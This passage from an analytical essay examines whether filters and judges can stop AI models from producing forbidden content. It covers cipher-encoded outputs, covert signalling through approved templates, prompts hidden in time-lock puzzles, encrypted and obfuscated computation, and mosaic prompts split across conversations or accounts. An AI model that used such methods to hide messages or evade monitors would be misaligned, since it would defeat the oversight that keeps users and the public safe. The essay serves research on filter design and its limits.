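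*NeuroFilter* (2026), which develops safeguards for AI agents that handle private data, tested this approach. The experiment used a cipher to disguise the outputs of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, an open-weight model, so that a text filter could not judge their content. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, still distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy in all but the earliest layers, though with slightly less confidence than without the cipher. The probes detect a malicious request before the model answers it, so they don't need to decode anything. But the experiment tested only one simple cipher, and an evader who knew about the probes might find a request that they miss.

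Glukhov and colleagues left internal methods out of their analysis because such methods can't offer clear guarantees. They regard a model's internal state as at best a proxy for the content of the text, and a probe (a classifier that reads that state) can make mistakes or be fooled. This is a good reason not to rely on a probe alone when the harm could be catastrophic, but a weaker reason to ignore probes, since the theorem shows that judging outputs offers no guarantee either.

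Encoding also limits what a proof of compliance shows. Suppose a reasoner commits to a record of its work and proves that the forbidden text D doesn't appear in it. If the record contains D only in encoded form, the proof is valid, but anyone with the key can still recover D. A record of the whole computation would normally include the step where D was encoded, so a search of every step would find D, but a record that starts after that step would pass the search.

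### A list of approved outputs

Another way to deal with codes is to permit only outputs on a list, without judging what they mean. Glukhov and colleagues propose templates with gaps. An email assistant, for instance, might have a template for reporting a meeting request, with gaps for the sender, date, time and topic. The model chooses the template, and ordinary software can fill the gaps from separately stored data. People can check every template in advance because there are relatively few. The gaps need limits too, since one that accepts any text could contain a coded message.

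The invariance premise doesn't apply to such a list, because whether a string passes depends on its form. Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a coded answer is extremely unlikely to match an approved template by chance. As a rough illustration, suppose there are 1,000 approved outputs of 100 letters each, and a cipher equally likely to produce any string of that length. The chance of a match is less than 1 in 10¹³⁸.

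The paper's argument about chance matches assumes that the evader chooses the code without looking at the list. An evader who knows the list can assign secret meanings to the approved outputs and send a message by choosing among them. The paper itself shows that two approved outputs are enough in principle, because each answer conveys one bit and a long enough series of answers can convey any message. Since the paper also endorses Kerckhoffs's principle, its argument about chance matches offers little reassurance by its own standards.

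The list does slow the evader down. With k approved outputs, one answer can convey at most log₂ k bits, which is 10 bits for a list of 1,024. A page of 3,000 characters, at the usual 8 bits per character, has 24,000 bits, so sending it would take at least 2,400 answers. Compressing the page first would reduce the number, but probably not to a handful. A provider is much more likely to notice hundreds of odd requests than one.

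To stop such signalling altogether, the provider can also restrict the inputs, so that users can't tell the model what the approved outputs are supposed to mean. If the list of inputs is fixed and the model always gives the same output for the same input, a table can replace the model. People can check each row, and users can't get anything from the table that isn't already in it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this would be far less useful than current language models, and that checking all the combinations could take an unreasonable amount of work.

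How much usefulness is lost depends on the job. An assistant that sorts email and schedules meetings might manage well with a few hundred templates, since most of its messages are routine. But a tutor has to respond to the mistake a particular student just made, and a research assistant has to answer questions nobody has asked before. A list of templates would block nearly all of their legitimate answers, because nobody could have approved them in advance.

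## Hiding content from a weaker judge, and computing on encrypted data

Few judges can work from a list of approved texts, so most must read each text and decide whether it looks suspicious. Gibberish is easy to block, so an evader would prefer a coded message that looks like ordinary text. The disguise only has to take more computing time to detect than the judge has.

### What a judge with limited time can tell apart

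Suppose a judge receives some ordinary texts and some disguised ones, and blocks those that seem disguised. The judge's advantage is

advantage = |P(block | disguised) − P(block | ordinary)|

The two kinds of text are computationally indistinguishable if no judge within a stated limit on computing time has more than a negligible advantage. Cryptographers define "negligible" relative to a security parameter λ, roughly the length of the key. As λ grows, the advantage must eventually fall below 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and so on.

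A judge in this position can no longer rely on blocking texts that look suspicious, as one could when coded answers looked like random characters. If the advantage is at most 0.001, a judge who blocks 1% of ordinary texts blocks at most 1.1% of disguised ones.

A time-lock puzzle creates this kind of disguise against a judge in a hurry. It is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of work. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The creator multiplies two large primes p and q to get n, and publishes n and a starting number r. To find the solution s, one squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, squares that, and so on, t times in all:

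s = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Then n = 77, and the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution s is 16. The creator knows the primes and can use a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1024 with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. (Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits.) Everyone else has to do the squarings in order, since each one needs the result of the last, and extra processors are little help. If the creator encrypts a message with s as the key, it stays locked for about as long as t squarings take.

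The formal definition requires that for some ε < 1, a solver limited to t^ε sequential steps can do only negligibly better than guessing which of two solutions a puzzle contains. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring meets this requirement. Cryptographers believe it does because nobody has found a general shortcut in decades of work, although a large quantum computer could factor n.

### Three theorems about outside filters

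*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) uses these puzzles to study filters that sit outside a language model. Such a filter may have learned from many trial runs of the model, but it has no access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The paper has a theorem for each of three kinds of filter.

| | Filter that reads prompts | Filter that reads answers | Filter that rewrites prompts |
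|---|---|---|---|
| For every... | source of innocent prompts with enough variety | model with enough variety in its answers, and every prompt | source of innocent prompts with enough variety |
| there exist... | a model and a source of disguised prompts | another model and a measure of harm | a model and a source of disguised prompts that share a secret key |
| that defeat... | every filter much faster than the model | every efficient filter, even one slower than the model | every efficient filter limited to certain edits |
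| assuming... | secure time-lock puzzles | secure time-lock puzzles | a watermark that survives those edits |

Ball and colleagues show how to hide an instruction from a prompt filter by putting it in a puzzle that the filter doesn't have time to solve. A language model writes by picking each word at random from the likely ones, so its text depends on a string of random numbers. When the puzzle takes the place of those numbers, the filter can't distinguish it from them, so the resulting prompt looks like any other. The model in the theorem has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. A useful filter must accept most innocent prompts, so it must also accept most of the disguised ones.

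Unlike the all-or-nothing theorem, this theorem doesn't rely on a secret code. The filter could find the instruction if it had time to do the same work as the model.

The formal theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and t were 10¹², it would cover only filters that take well under a million steps. The theorem doesn't prove Ball and colleagues' conclusion that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability, because a filter that takes a tenth as many steps as the model might well be outside its scope. The hidden instruction is also very short, just long enough to pick an entry from a list of harmful prompts that the model already has. The filter's advantage is small but not negligible in the technical sense.

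These limits disappear if the model and the evader share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it. The instruction can then be longer, and the theorem covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one much slower than the model. The theorem also no longer needs time-lock puzzles, only standard assumptions about encryption.

Once the model has unlocked the instruction, it answers in plain language, so a filter that reads the answer might still catch it. In the theorem on output filters, the model therefore hides a puzzle in its answer. The model only has to create the puzzle, which is quick for anyone who knows the primes, so the puzzle can be far too hard for the model to solve. This is why the theorem can cover filters that take more time than the model.

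The result depends on how the proof defines harm. Neither the model nor the filter is allowed to use the measure of harm, which can take far longer to compute than either of them can run. The measure was also chosen for the proof, and it rates an answer by solving the puzzle and evaluating the message inside. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that if harmful answers were easy to recognize, filtering them would be trivial, so the theorem doesn't prevent a judge from finding a weapon design written in plain English.

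The puzzle's difficulty does matter if someone will later open it. In the formal proof, solving the puzzle takes about 2^λ steps, which is too many for anyone to complete at a realistic λ. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle also works if the theorem covers only faster filters. A user might spend a month of computing time on a single answer, but no provider would spend that long checking each one.

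Ball and colleagues also consider answers whose harm is hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a firm away from certain clients. They conclude that the only way to judge an answer's harmfulness is "to execute it in the world". But the theorem shows only that some measure of harm, built around a puzzle, defeats all efficient filters. It doesn't show that a careful reader would miss the discrimination in the business plan.

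**Rewriting prompts.** A filter could destroy a puzzle hidden in the choice of words by rewording every prompt before passing it on, because changing a few words changes the numbers the model recovers. Ball and colleagues therefore use a watermark, a statistical pattern in a text that only someone with the key can detect. If the watermark survives every edit the filter is allowed to make, the model will still detect it and respond with something harmful. The filter can prevent this only by rejecting the prompt, but it can't tell marked prompts from innocent ones, so it would have to reject the innocent ones too.

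The watermark in this proof only switches the harmful behaviour on, so the harmful content must come from the model. The informal statement of the theorem omits the secret key that the model and the prompt writer must share, though the formal statement includes it. The theorem's main limit is that it covers only a certain class of edits to the prompt. According to Ball and colleagues, nobody knows how to make a watermark that survives all edits, so a filter that rewrites prompts freely enough would fall outside the theorem.

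### Some models or every model

All three theorems show that some models defeat outside filters, but not that every model does. For example, a model that ignores its prompt and always prints the same harmless sentence needs no filter. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorems by saying that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

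How much this matters depends on who relies on the filter. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, a regulator can't have one outside filter that is guaranteed to work on every company's model. A company that trained its own model has other evidence about how the model behaves, and the theorems don't show that its filter will fail.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), concedes that the model it constructs may behave in a contrived way. But it argues that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. In its small-scale experiments, ordinary ciphers generally helped harmful prompts get past two lightweight filters, and a production model decoded and answered some prompts that it refused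 in plain text. So a model can do some of what the proof requires without being malicious, just by following instructions that the filter can't follow.

The title of the earlier version refers to the idea that an AI's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as capable as the model would itself need a safety check, and that if we could trust the filter, we might as well use it instead of the model. Proof-carrying code shows that the separation is sometimes possible, because a simple checker can control programs from a much cleverer producer. The theorems don't rule this out, since they assume a filter that accepts most innocent prompts, while the checker rejects every program that lacks a proof, including harmless ones.

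### Would seeing the internals be enough?

Ball and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the model's architecture and weights, and that an auditing body should have that access. In the model they describe, a reader of the program would easily notice the part that looks for puzzles and solves them. But their theorems show only that a judge outside the model can fail. Cryptography also has ways of hiding content from a judge who sees every operation.

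**Fully homomorphic encryption** allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A much simpler scheme shows how this is possible. Suppose a client wants a server to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. The client adds a secret number to each, 41 to the 3 and 86 to the 5, and sends 44 and 91. The server adds these and returns 135. The client subtracts 41 + 86 = 127 and gets 8. (To hide the numbers properly, the client would pick the secret numbers at random and do the arithmetic on a fixed range that wraps around, like hours on a clock.)

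This scheme can only add. A fully homomorphic scheme can also multiply encrypted numbers, and any computation of a fixed size can be broken down into additions and multiplications. For a function f and an input x, the scheme must satisfy

Decrypt(Evaluate(f, Encrypt(x))) = f(x)

The scheme must also make encryptions of any two equal-length inputs computationally indistinguishable. Cryptographers had wanted such a scheme for about thirty years, according to The Stack, before Craig Gentry showed in 2009 how to build one.

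*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a language model. The client encrypts a prompt and sends it to a server, which runs the model and returns an encrypted result that only the client can read. The model's weights, the prompt's length and the running time are visible to the server, but the prompt and everything the model computes from it stay encrypted. A judge with full access to the server could record every operation and confirm that the model ran correctly, without learning whether the prompt was about weapons. Having more computing power than the model wouldn't help the judge unless it was enough to break the encryption.

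The client still has to write the question and read the answer in the clear. A judge who also watches the client's computer will see both, so encryption protects an evader only if some of the work happens where the judge isn't looking. (Several machines can also compute on data that the client has split into shares, as long as they don't pool them.)

**Program obfuscation** hides how a program works instead of the data it works on. Ideally, someone with the obfuscated code could learn nothing beyond what they could learn by running it. Boaz Barak and co-authors showed in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. Roughly, they designed programs that output a secret when given a working copy of their own code. Anyone who has the code can supply that copy, even if it is obfuscated, while someone who can only run the program can't.

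They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. The standard definition, given in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), requires that two circuits (programs of fixed size) have computationally indistinguishable obfuscated versions if they are equally large and give the same output on every input. This is hard to achieve efficiently but easy with unlimited time. As *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains, one can replace each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that gives the same outputs, which makes the two obfuscated versions identical.

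The two programs from earlier both print 42 on every input, but only one first works out a weapon design. If we pad them to the same size and obfuscate them, a judge with the complete code can't tell which is which. That is a serious problem for a rule about how a program reaches its output. The evader doesn't gain much, though, since the program still prints only 42. In the version with unlimited time, both programs become the same circuit, and it's no longer clear that either one works out the design.

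The evader would gain more from a program that does output the design, perhaps only when given a password. Such a program doesn't do the same thing as a harmless one, so the definition doesn't guarantee that a judge can't tell them apart. But *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) mentions a result by Goldwasser and Rothblum that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is also the best possible obfuscation. If another way of writing the program at the same size would hide its purpose, the obfuscated version hides it at least as well.

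### What it costs to compute in secret

Early obfuscation methods produced extremely large programs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* cites constructions whose output grew as s^10.92 for a program of size s, later reduced to s⁵. For a program with 1,000 parts, that is about 10³³ and 10¹⁵, ignoring constant factors. The output of newer methods grows much more slowly when there is a short proof that the two programs being compared do the same thing.

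Homomorphic encryption is much closer to practical use, but it is still slow. *FHECore* (2026) reports that even simple functions take between 100 and 100,000 times as long on encrypted data. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a small model by 2026 standards, on one H100 data-centre graphics processor and took 366 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

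Those times cover only reading the prompt. For writing the answer, *ROSETTA* (2026) reports "1.3-6.8 m" per token, presumably minutes, on models up to the size of Llama-3-8B. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 6.5 to 34 hours.

Memory is a problem too. *Rosemary* (2026) puts the demand for Llama-3-8B at about 112 terabytes, but the figure depends heavily on the design, and Fan and colleagues used 59 gibibytes of graphics processor memory. Special hardware may speed up the computation. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel's research chip Heracles does the basic operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor.

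Anyone can download Llama-3-8B and run it unencrypted on their own computer, without a judge, so even an evader who might wait a day and a half for the answer to a single question has no need to encrypt it. Encryption helps only when the evader needs somebody else's machine, mostly for models too large to run at home, and it adds the most computation to those models. For now, the amount of computation homomorphic encryption requires probably stops more evaders than any rule against it would.

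### Requiring computation to be readable

If the overhead of encrypted computation keeps falling, a rule could require every computation to be readable, so that the judge rejects anything whose content it can't inspect. This works against encrypted computation because the judge can refuse to run an encrypted prompt without knowing what it is about.

The drawback of a strict readability rule is that most people who want to compute in private have good reasons. Hospitals and banks may want to use outside computers without showing their records to whoever runs them. Communications of the ACM reported that in 2022, Mastercard and the government of Singapore tested encrypted computation for detecting money laundering. A strict readability rule would have blocked that project. It would also conflict with the right not to reveal one's thoughts that McCarthy-Jones proposes.

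The rule would also have to define "readable". The disguised prompts in the theorem on input filters are readable in the ordinary sense, so a ban on random-looking data wouldn't affect them. To exclude them, the rule would have to require an explanation for every choice of words. A provider can partly meet this requirement for its own model by drawing the random numbers itself, which leaves nowhere to hide a puzzle. But people can't explain why they chose one word over another, so applying the requirement to users would forbid nearly everything they write.

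A less restrictive rule could apply the thought predicate to the encrypted data. The server would run the test alongside the computation and produce an encrypted verdict. The client would then decrypt the verdict and give a zero-knowledge proof that it is "permitted". A hospital could show that it had followed the rule without revealing its records. But running the predicate on encrypted data would make an already very slow computation slower. The client might also write the prompt in code before encrypting it, and the code would be as hard to test as it would be in an unencrypted prompt.

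## Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden conclusion

Codes and encryption hide forbidden content from the judge. An evader doesn't need to hide anything if every step of the reasoning is permitted and the forbidden result appears only when someone puts the steps together. The judge can then read every step in plain language, apply the predicate to it correctly, and still fail to prevent the result.

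### Properties that survive composition

A property is closed under composition if pieces that have the property always form a whole that has it too. Even numbers are closed under addition, because the sum of two even numbers is always even. Odd numbers aren't, since 3 + 5 = 8, although they are closed under multiplication. So whether a property is closed depends on how the pieces are combined as well as on the property itself.

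The same is true of rules about text. If neither of two texts contains the letter q, joining them end to end can't produce one. But joining two texts that don't contain the text D can produce D, if the first ends with the first half of D and the second begins with the rest. Even an exact syntactic rule that any computer can check may therefore fail when someone combines pieces that each satisfy it.

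Someone who learns two things can also draw conclusions from them. A definition of composition for reasoning should therefore include whatever follows from the pieces, not just the pieces joined end to end.

### The smallest failure

Let a and b be two pieces of information and f the forbidden conclusion, and suppose there is only one rule of inference:

a and b give f

No one can use the rule without both a and b. A judge who checks each piece separately will therefore correctly conclude that f doesn't follow from it, even though someone who has both pieces can derive f.

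This can't happen if every rule has a single premise, such as "a gives c" or "c gives f". Any derivation of f is then a chain that starts from one piece. Anyone with that piece can reach f without the others, so the piece fails the judge's test by itself, and the judge can examine the pieces separately without missing any derivation of f.

A conclusion usually depends on several premises together. "The shop closes at five" and "It is now six" together imply that the shop is closed, but neither implies it alone. Modus ponens, one of the most basic rules of logic, also has two premises, "p" and "if p then q", which together imply "q".

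If everyone already knows b, then a alone is enough to reach f, and a judge who wants to prevent f has to forbid a. The right verdict on a can therefore change when b becomes common knowledge, even though a itself has not changed.

### Spera's framework

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) builds a general framework around this example for AI systems that combine separate tools and agents, using directed hypergraphs. In an ordinary directed graph, each arrow leads from one point to another, so it can represent only single-premise rules. In a directed hypergraph, an arrow can start from several points and applies only if all of them are present. Spera's points are capabilities, such as searching a database, but they could just as well be pieces of knowledge.

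The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that can be reached from A. To compute it, start with A, add the results of every rule whose premises are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. One of Spera's examples is software that books a trip. Three of its rules, slightly reworded, are enough here:

- request → flight search, hotel search, visa check
- customer profile + flight search + hotel search → best price
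- best price + visa check → flight booking

When the process starts with the request and the customer profile, the first round adds the two searches and the visa check, the second adds the best price, and the third adds the flight booking. The process stops after the first round if it starts with only the request, and adds nothing if it starts with only the profile.

Suppose that booking a flight is forbidden. A set is unsafe if its closure contains a forbidden item. It is a minimal unsafe set if it is unsafe but removing any one of its members would make it safe. In this example there are five:

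- flight booking
- best price, visa check
- best price, request
- customer profile, request
- customer profile, flight search, hotel search, visa check

Every unsafe set contains at least one of these five, so these are exactly the combinations a judge has to prevent. A judge who rules on each item separately, and gives everyone the same verdict, has to ban at least one item from each of the five. Besides flight booking itself, the judge has to ban at least two other items. Banning the customer profile and the best price would work, but the software also needs the best price to book hotels.

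Spera proves with the a, b, f example that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. To Spera's knowledge, this is the first formal proof for systems of this kind, though Spera acknowledges that the effect "is not a new mathematical observation". Rules such as "a and b give f" are Horn clauses, and van Emden and Kowalski analysed the same closure procedure for them in 1976. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera's follow-up, proves that the framework is equivalent to a simple fragment of the database language Datalog and so doesn't require a new theory of computation.

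Spera also has a commercial interest in the subject. He works for the company Minerva CQ, and the first paper states that a provisional patent covers its methods. Readers can check the a, b, f example in a minute, whatever anyone's motives, but some of the paper's other claims are weaker.

One of these claims is that items have diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more to the closure of a larger set than to the closure of a smaller one. The a, b, f example contradicts this. Adding b to an empty set adds one item to the closure, b itself, while adding b to a set that contains a adds two, b and f. The paper's guarantee for a method of choosing items one at a time depends on this claim, so the guarantee fails too.

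The paper also reports that 42.6% of the 900 recorded tool-using runs it sampled contained a step with joint prerequisites. That suggests such steps are common in ordinary software tasks, but not that they are often dangerous.

### How hard it is to find the dangerous combinations

According to Spera, deciding whether a set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and the coNP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

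But the paper's own closure algorithm can solve this problem quickly. A set B passes the test if cl(B) contains a forbidden item and the closure no longer contains one when any single member of B is left out. Testing a set of 20 items takes at most 21 runs of the algorithm, each taking time proportional to the size of the hypergraph. The claim therefore can't be right unless P = NP, in which case all coNP-complete problems would have fast solutions. The follow-up paper repeats the claim.

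Spera's proof starts from the mistaken assumption that it is hard to decide whether a given set is a minimal transversal. A transversal of several sets includes at least one member of each, like the judge's list of bans above, and it is minimal if no member can be left out. Checking this is easy for the same reason as before. The hard question is whether a list of minimal transversals is complete. Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026), in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can always answer it if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This is a widely used conjecture that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve.

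Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take a long time simply because there are so many. Suppose f requires 20 intermediate results, each of which follows from either of two pieces. Choosing one piece for each result gives 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, or more than a million. *Unique key Horn functions* (2020) describes a method that lists, with only a polynomial delay between one and the next, all the minimal sets from which everything else follows. It also works for minimal unsafe sets if we add rules by which each forbidden item gives everything else. (If the evader can start only from certain pieces, the task includes listing minimal transversals, so there is no such method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.)

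A judge might also want to know the smallest number of permitted pieces that yield f. *Complexity Results for Implication Bases of Convex Geometries* (2022) proves that finding the smallest set from which everything else follows is NP-hard, which is equivalent to an earlier result by Lucchesi and Osborn about databases. The result carries over to f because, when the only rule for f requires all the other items as premises, the smallest set of permitted pieces that yields f is also the smallest that yields everything else. So unless P = NP, no fast method can find the smallest number in every case.

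Spera proposes to compute the list of minimal unsafe sets in advance and check every new combination against it. The list may help people see which combinations matter, but a judge can decide whether someone may have one more piece without it, by computing the closure of what that person would then have, which is quick. Both methods assume that somebody has already written down the rules, and for an open-ended subject such as weapon design that is probably much harder than any of the computations.

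### Older results on composing secure systems

Computer security researcher Daryl McCullough showed in 1988 that two systems can each keep secrets from users without clearance and still leak them once someone connects the two. This could happen if one system displayed the key of a one-time pad and the other displayed the encrypted message.

McCullough also proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, that still holds when systems are connected in this way. In 1994 John McLean published a general theory of which security properties are preserved under which kinds of connection. Schneider cites McLean's work for the proof that information flow can't be judged from single runs. This makes such leaks harder to analyse than the a, b, f example, where a single history shows whether someone has both pieces.

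A designer can still apply the same remedy, which is to replace a property that fails under composition with a stricter one that holds. In the a, b, f example, "does not include b" is a property that holds, because people can combine as many pieces without b as they like and never reach f. The drawback is that nobody is allowed to have b, even people who would never have come across a.

### The mosaic argument

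Glukhov and colleagues make the same point about language models. They start from the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meaning of its parts and on the way they fit together. In their notation, a forbidden text w is

w = S({e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ})

where e₁ to eₙ are permitted pieces and S is the structure that combines them. A user who knows S can request each piece in a separate conversation, so the judge never sees anything forbidden. They call requests of this kind mosaic prompts, and note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics: several robots each do something that seems innocent, and together they poison someone.

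Unlike the argument from codes, this one applies to syntactic rules as well as semantic ones. It depends only on the judge considering outputs one at a time, not on how the judge decides which to permit.

The argument is weaker if S contains most of the information. Every text consists of letters, and any useful model must be able to output letters, but someone who knows how to arrange them into a weapon design already has the design. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the letters would give that person nothing new. Likewise, the model contributed nothing in the one-time pad case where the key was worked out from the forbidden message.

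We can include the structure, s, as a third premise, so that a, b and s together give f. Someone who doesn't know s can't do harm with a and b. The mosaic argument is most worrying when the pieces are hard to obtain and the way to combine them is common knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues say the risk has to be assessed case by case, and they cite studies from 2023 in which people already used the approach to produce phishing attacks.

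Glukhov and colleagues also describe defence as futile in most cases, because the judge can't know the wider context that a piece belongs to. That is true of a judge who sees only one conversation, but a provider can keep a record of everything a user has asked. The researchers leave such "global" methods out of their analysis but expect them to remain vulnerable, mainly because a user can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. This is a serious practical problem, but only when the judge can't see all of a user's requests.

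### Judging the whole history

The main reply to the mosaic argument is therefore to apply the predicate to everything a reasoner has obtained so far, rather than to each step separately. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind, if it can only watch a run and halt it, can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "nothing bad ever happens". More precisely, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has broken it irreparably by some finite point, whatever happens afterward.

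Such a monitor can't let a later step make an earlier one acceptable, as happens when the security researcher works out an attack in order to block it. It can rule out a run only by halting it at some finite point, so every run it rules out has an initial part that no later step can make acceptable.

"Never derives f" is a safety property because no later step can undo deriving f. "Nobody waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property, because the resource may still arrive however long someone has waited. Adding a fixed deadline makes it one, since the rule is broken if the resource hasn't arrived by then.

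Even so, a monitor can't necessarily enforce the deadline. As Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) explain in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, a monitor can observe some events, such as the passing of time, but can't prevent them. It can enforce "no login within three minutes of a failure" by refusing logins. But it can't enforce "every request leads to a delivery within three minutes", because it can't stop time or make the delivery happen. Basin and colleagues also require a procedure that always finishes checking whether the next action would break the rule. If the check means predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure.

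The distinction between seeing an event and preventing it matters a lot in the a, b, f example. If a language model has to write out f before the user can have it, the judge can permit a and b to everyone and block only f. But an evader who has both pieces can derive f in their head or on their own computer. The judge can't prevent that and probably won't even see it. The last event the judge controls is the release of the second piece, so that is when it has to act:

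| The reasoner already has | Asks for a | Asks for b |
|---|---|---|
| neither | permit | permit |
| a | permit | block |
| b | block | permit |

A judge without memory treats every request as if it were in the top row, so it gives both pieces to anyone who asks for them separately. Remembering earlier requests is enough to catch the split. With more pieces and rules, the judge records everything the reasoner has, computes the closure of that record plus the new piece, and blocks the piece if the closure contains f.

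But the judge must now block b for everyone who has a, whatever their purpose. Some of them will need both pieces for legitimate work, and how much harm this does depends on how widely useful the pieces are. The verdict also depends on the order of the requests, so two researchers with identical plans may end up with different pieces because one asked for a first and the other asked for b.

The judge's record also has to include what the reasoner learned elsewhere. If someone has read *a* in a library book, their record is still "neither", so the judge will release *b*. If *a* is in every library, a cautious judge has to assume that everyone knows it and refuse *b* to everyone. The judge also has to keep its records permanently, because a reasoner still has a piece of knowledge after using it. If the judge deletes its records after a month, an evader can get both pieces by waiting a month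 between requests.

The closure test is also stricter than the rule it is supposed to enforce, because it treats people as if they draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. Fermat's last theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics, but mathematicians who knew those axioms spent decades looking for a proof. If f had been a proof of the theorem, a judge using the closure test would have had to stop people from learning the axioms. The judge could instead count only conclusions reachable in a limited number of steps, but it would then have to estimate how far each reasoner can get. If it underestimated a clever evader, the evader could still reach f.

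## Reasoning divided among several minds

A judge who applies the predicate to a reasoner's whole history can still miss a conclusion that two people reach together. If Alice has learned a and Bob has learned b, f doesn't follow from either history, but they can derive it as soon as they talk. The partners can also be AI models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own.

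Once Alice and Bob have talked, at least one of them knows f, and a judge who later reads that person's history will find f there. It is harder to know what to do when a group uses a conclusion that no member ever holds.

### Splitting a secret

Suppose a dealer has a secret bit s and tosses a coin to get a random bit r. Alice receives r, and Bob receives s XOR r, which is 0 if s and r are equal and 1 if they differ.

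| s | Alice's share (r) | Bob's share (s XOR r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever s is, Alice's share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is Bob's. If they combine their shares with XOR, r cancels out and they get s. This is a one-time pad in which one person has the key and the other has the encrypted message, so a judge who sees only one share learns nothing about s, even with unlimited computing time.

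The dealer can split a text of any length this way, one bit at a time, so no test of a single share's content can reveal whether the text was forbidden. The judge could still block everything that looks random, or watch the dealer, who has the whole text before splitting it.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, extended the idea to larger groups. He started from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, every group of five needs its own lock that none of its members can open but each of the other six scientists can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys.

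In Shamir's (k, n) threshold scheme, each of n people gets a single number. Any k of them can recover the secret, and any k − 1 learn nothing about it. The scheme works because two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1.

For example, suppose the secret is 6 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a line that starts at 6 and has a random slope, say q(x) = 6 + 4x, and does all the arithmetic with remainders after division by 11. Alice gets q(1) = 10, Bob gets q(2) = 3 and Carol gets q(3) = 7. Any two of them can work out the line and find q(0) = 6. Bob alone can't rule out any secret, because the line 1 + x also passes through his point, and so does exactly one line for each of the other possible secrets. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all 11 possible secrets remain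 equally likely.

A threshold scheme can also keep a secret both safe and recoverable when a judge seizes some of the shares. With five people and k = 3, a judge who confiscates two shares learns nothing about the secret, and the other three people can still recover it. Shamir adds that the dealer can replace the polynomial from time to time with a new one for the same secret. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, so a judge who confiscates one share a year never gets three that match.

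### Computing with the shares

Unlike the dealer, who knew the secret before splitting it, a group using secure multiparty computation can work out something new without anyone needing to know it beforehand. Lindell (2021), in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, explains the standard definition of security by imagining a helper everyone trusts. The members send the helper their private inputs, and the helper does the computation and sends each member the result. A real protocol, which has no helper, is secure if an attacker can do no more harm than they could with the helper present.

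Addition is easy. Suppose Alice's private number is 6 and Bob's is 3. They each split their number into three shares, one per person, and then everyone adds the two shares they hold, again taking the remainder after division by 11.

| | Alice (x = 1) | Bob (x = 2) | Carol (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 6, from 6 + 4x | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Shares of 3, from 3 + 9x | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Sum of the two shares | 0 | 2 | 4 |

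The bottom row lies on the line 9 + 2x, so its entries are shares of 9, the correct total, which nobody has seen yet. If the group reveals the total to everyone, Alice can subtract her own number to get Bob's. The protocol can't prevent this because, as Lindell puts it, multiparty computation secures the process but not the output.

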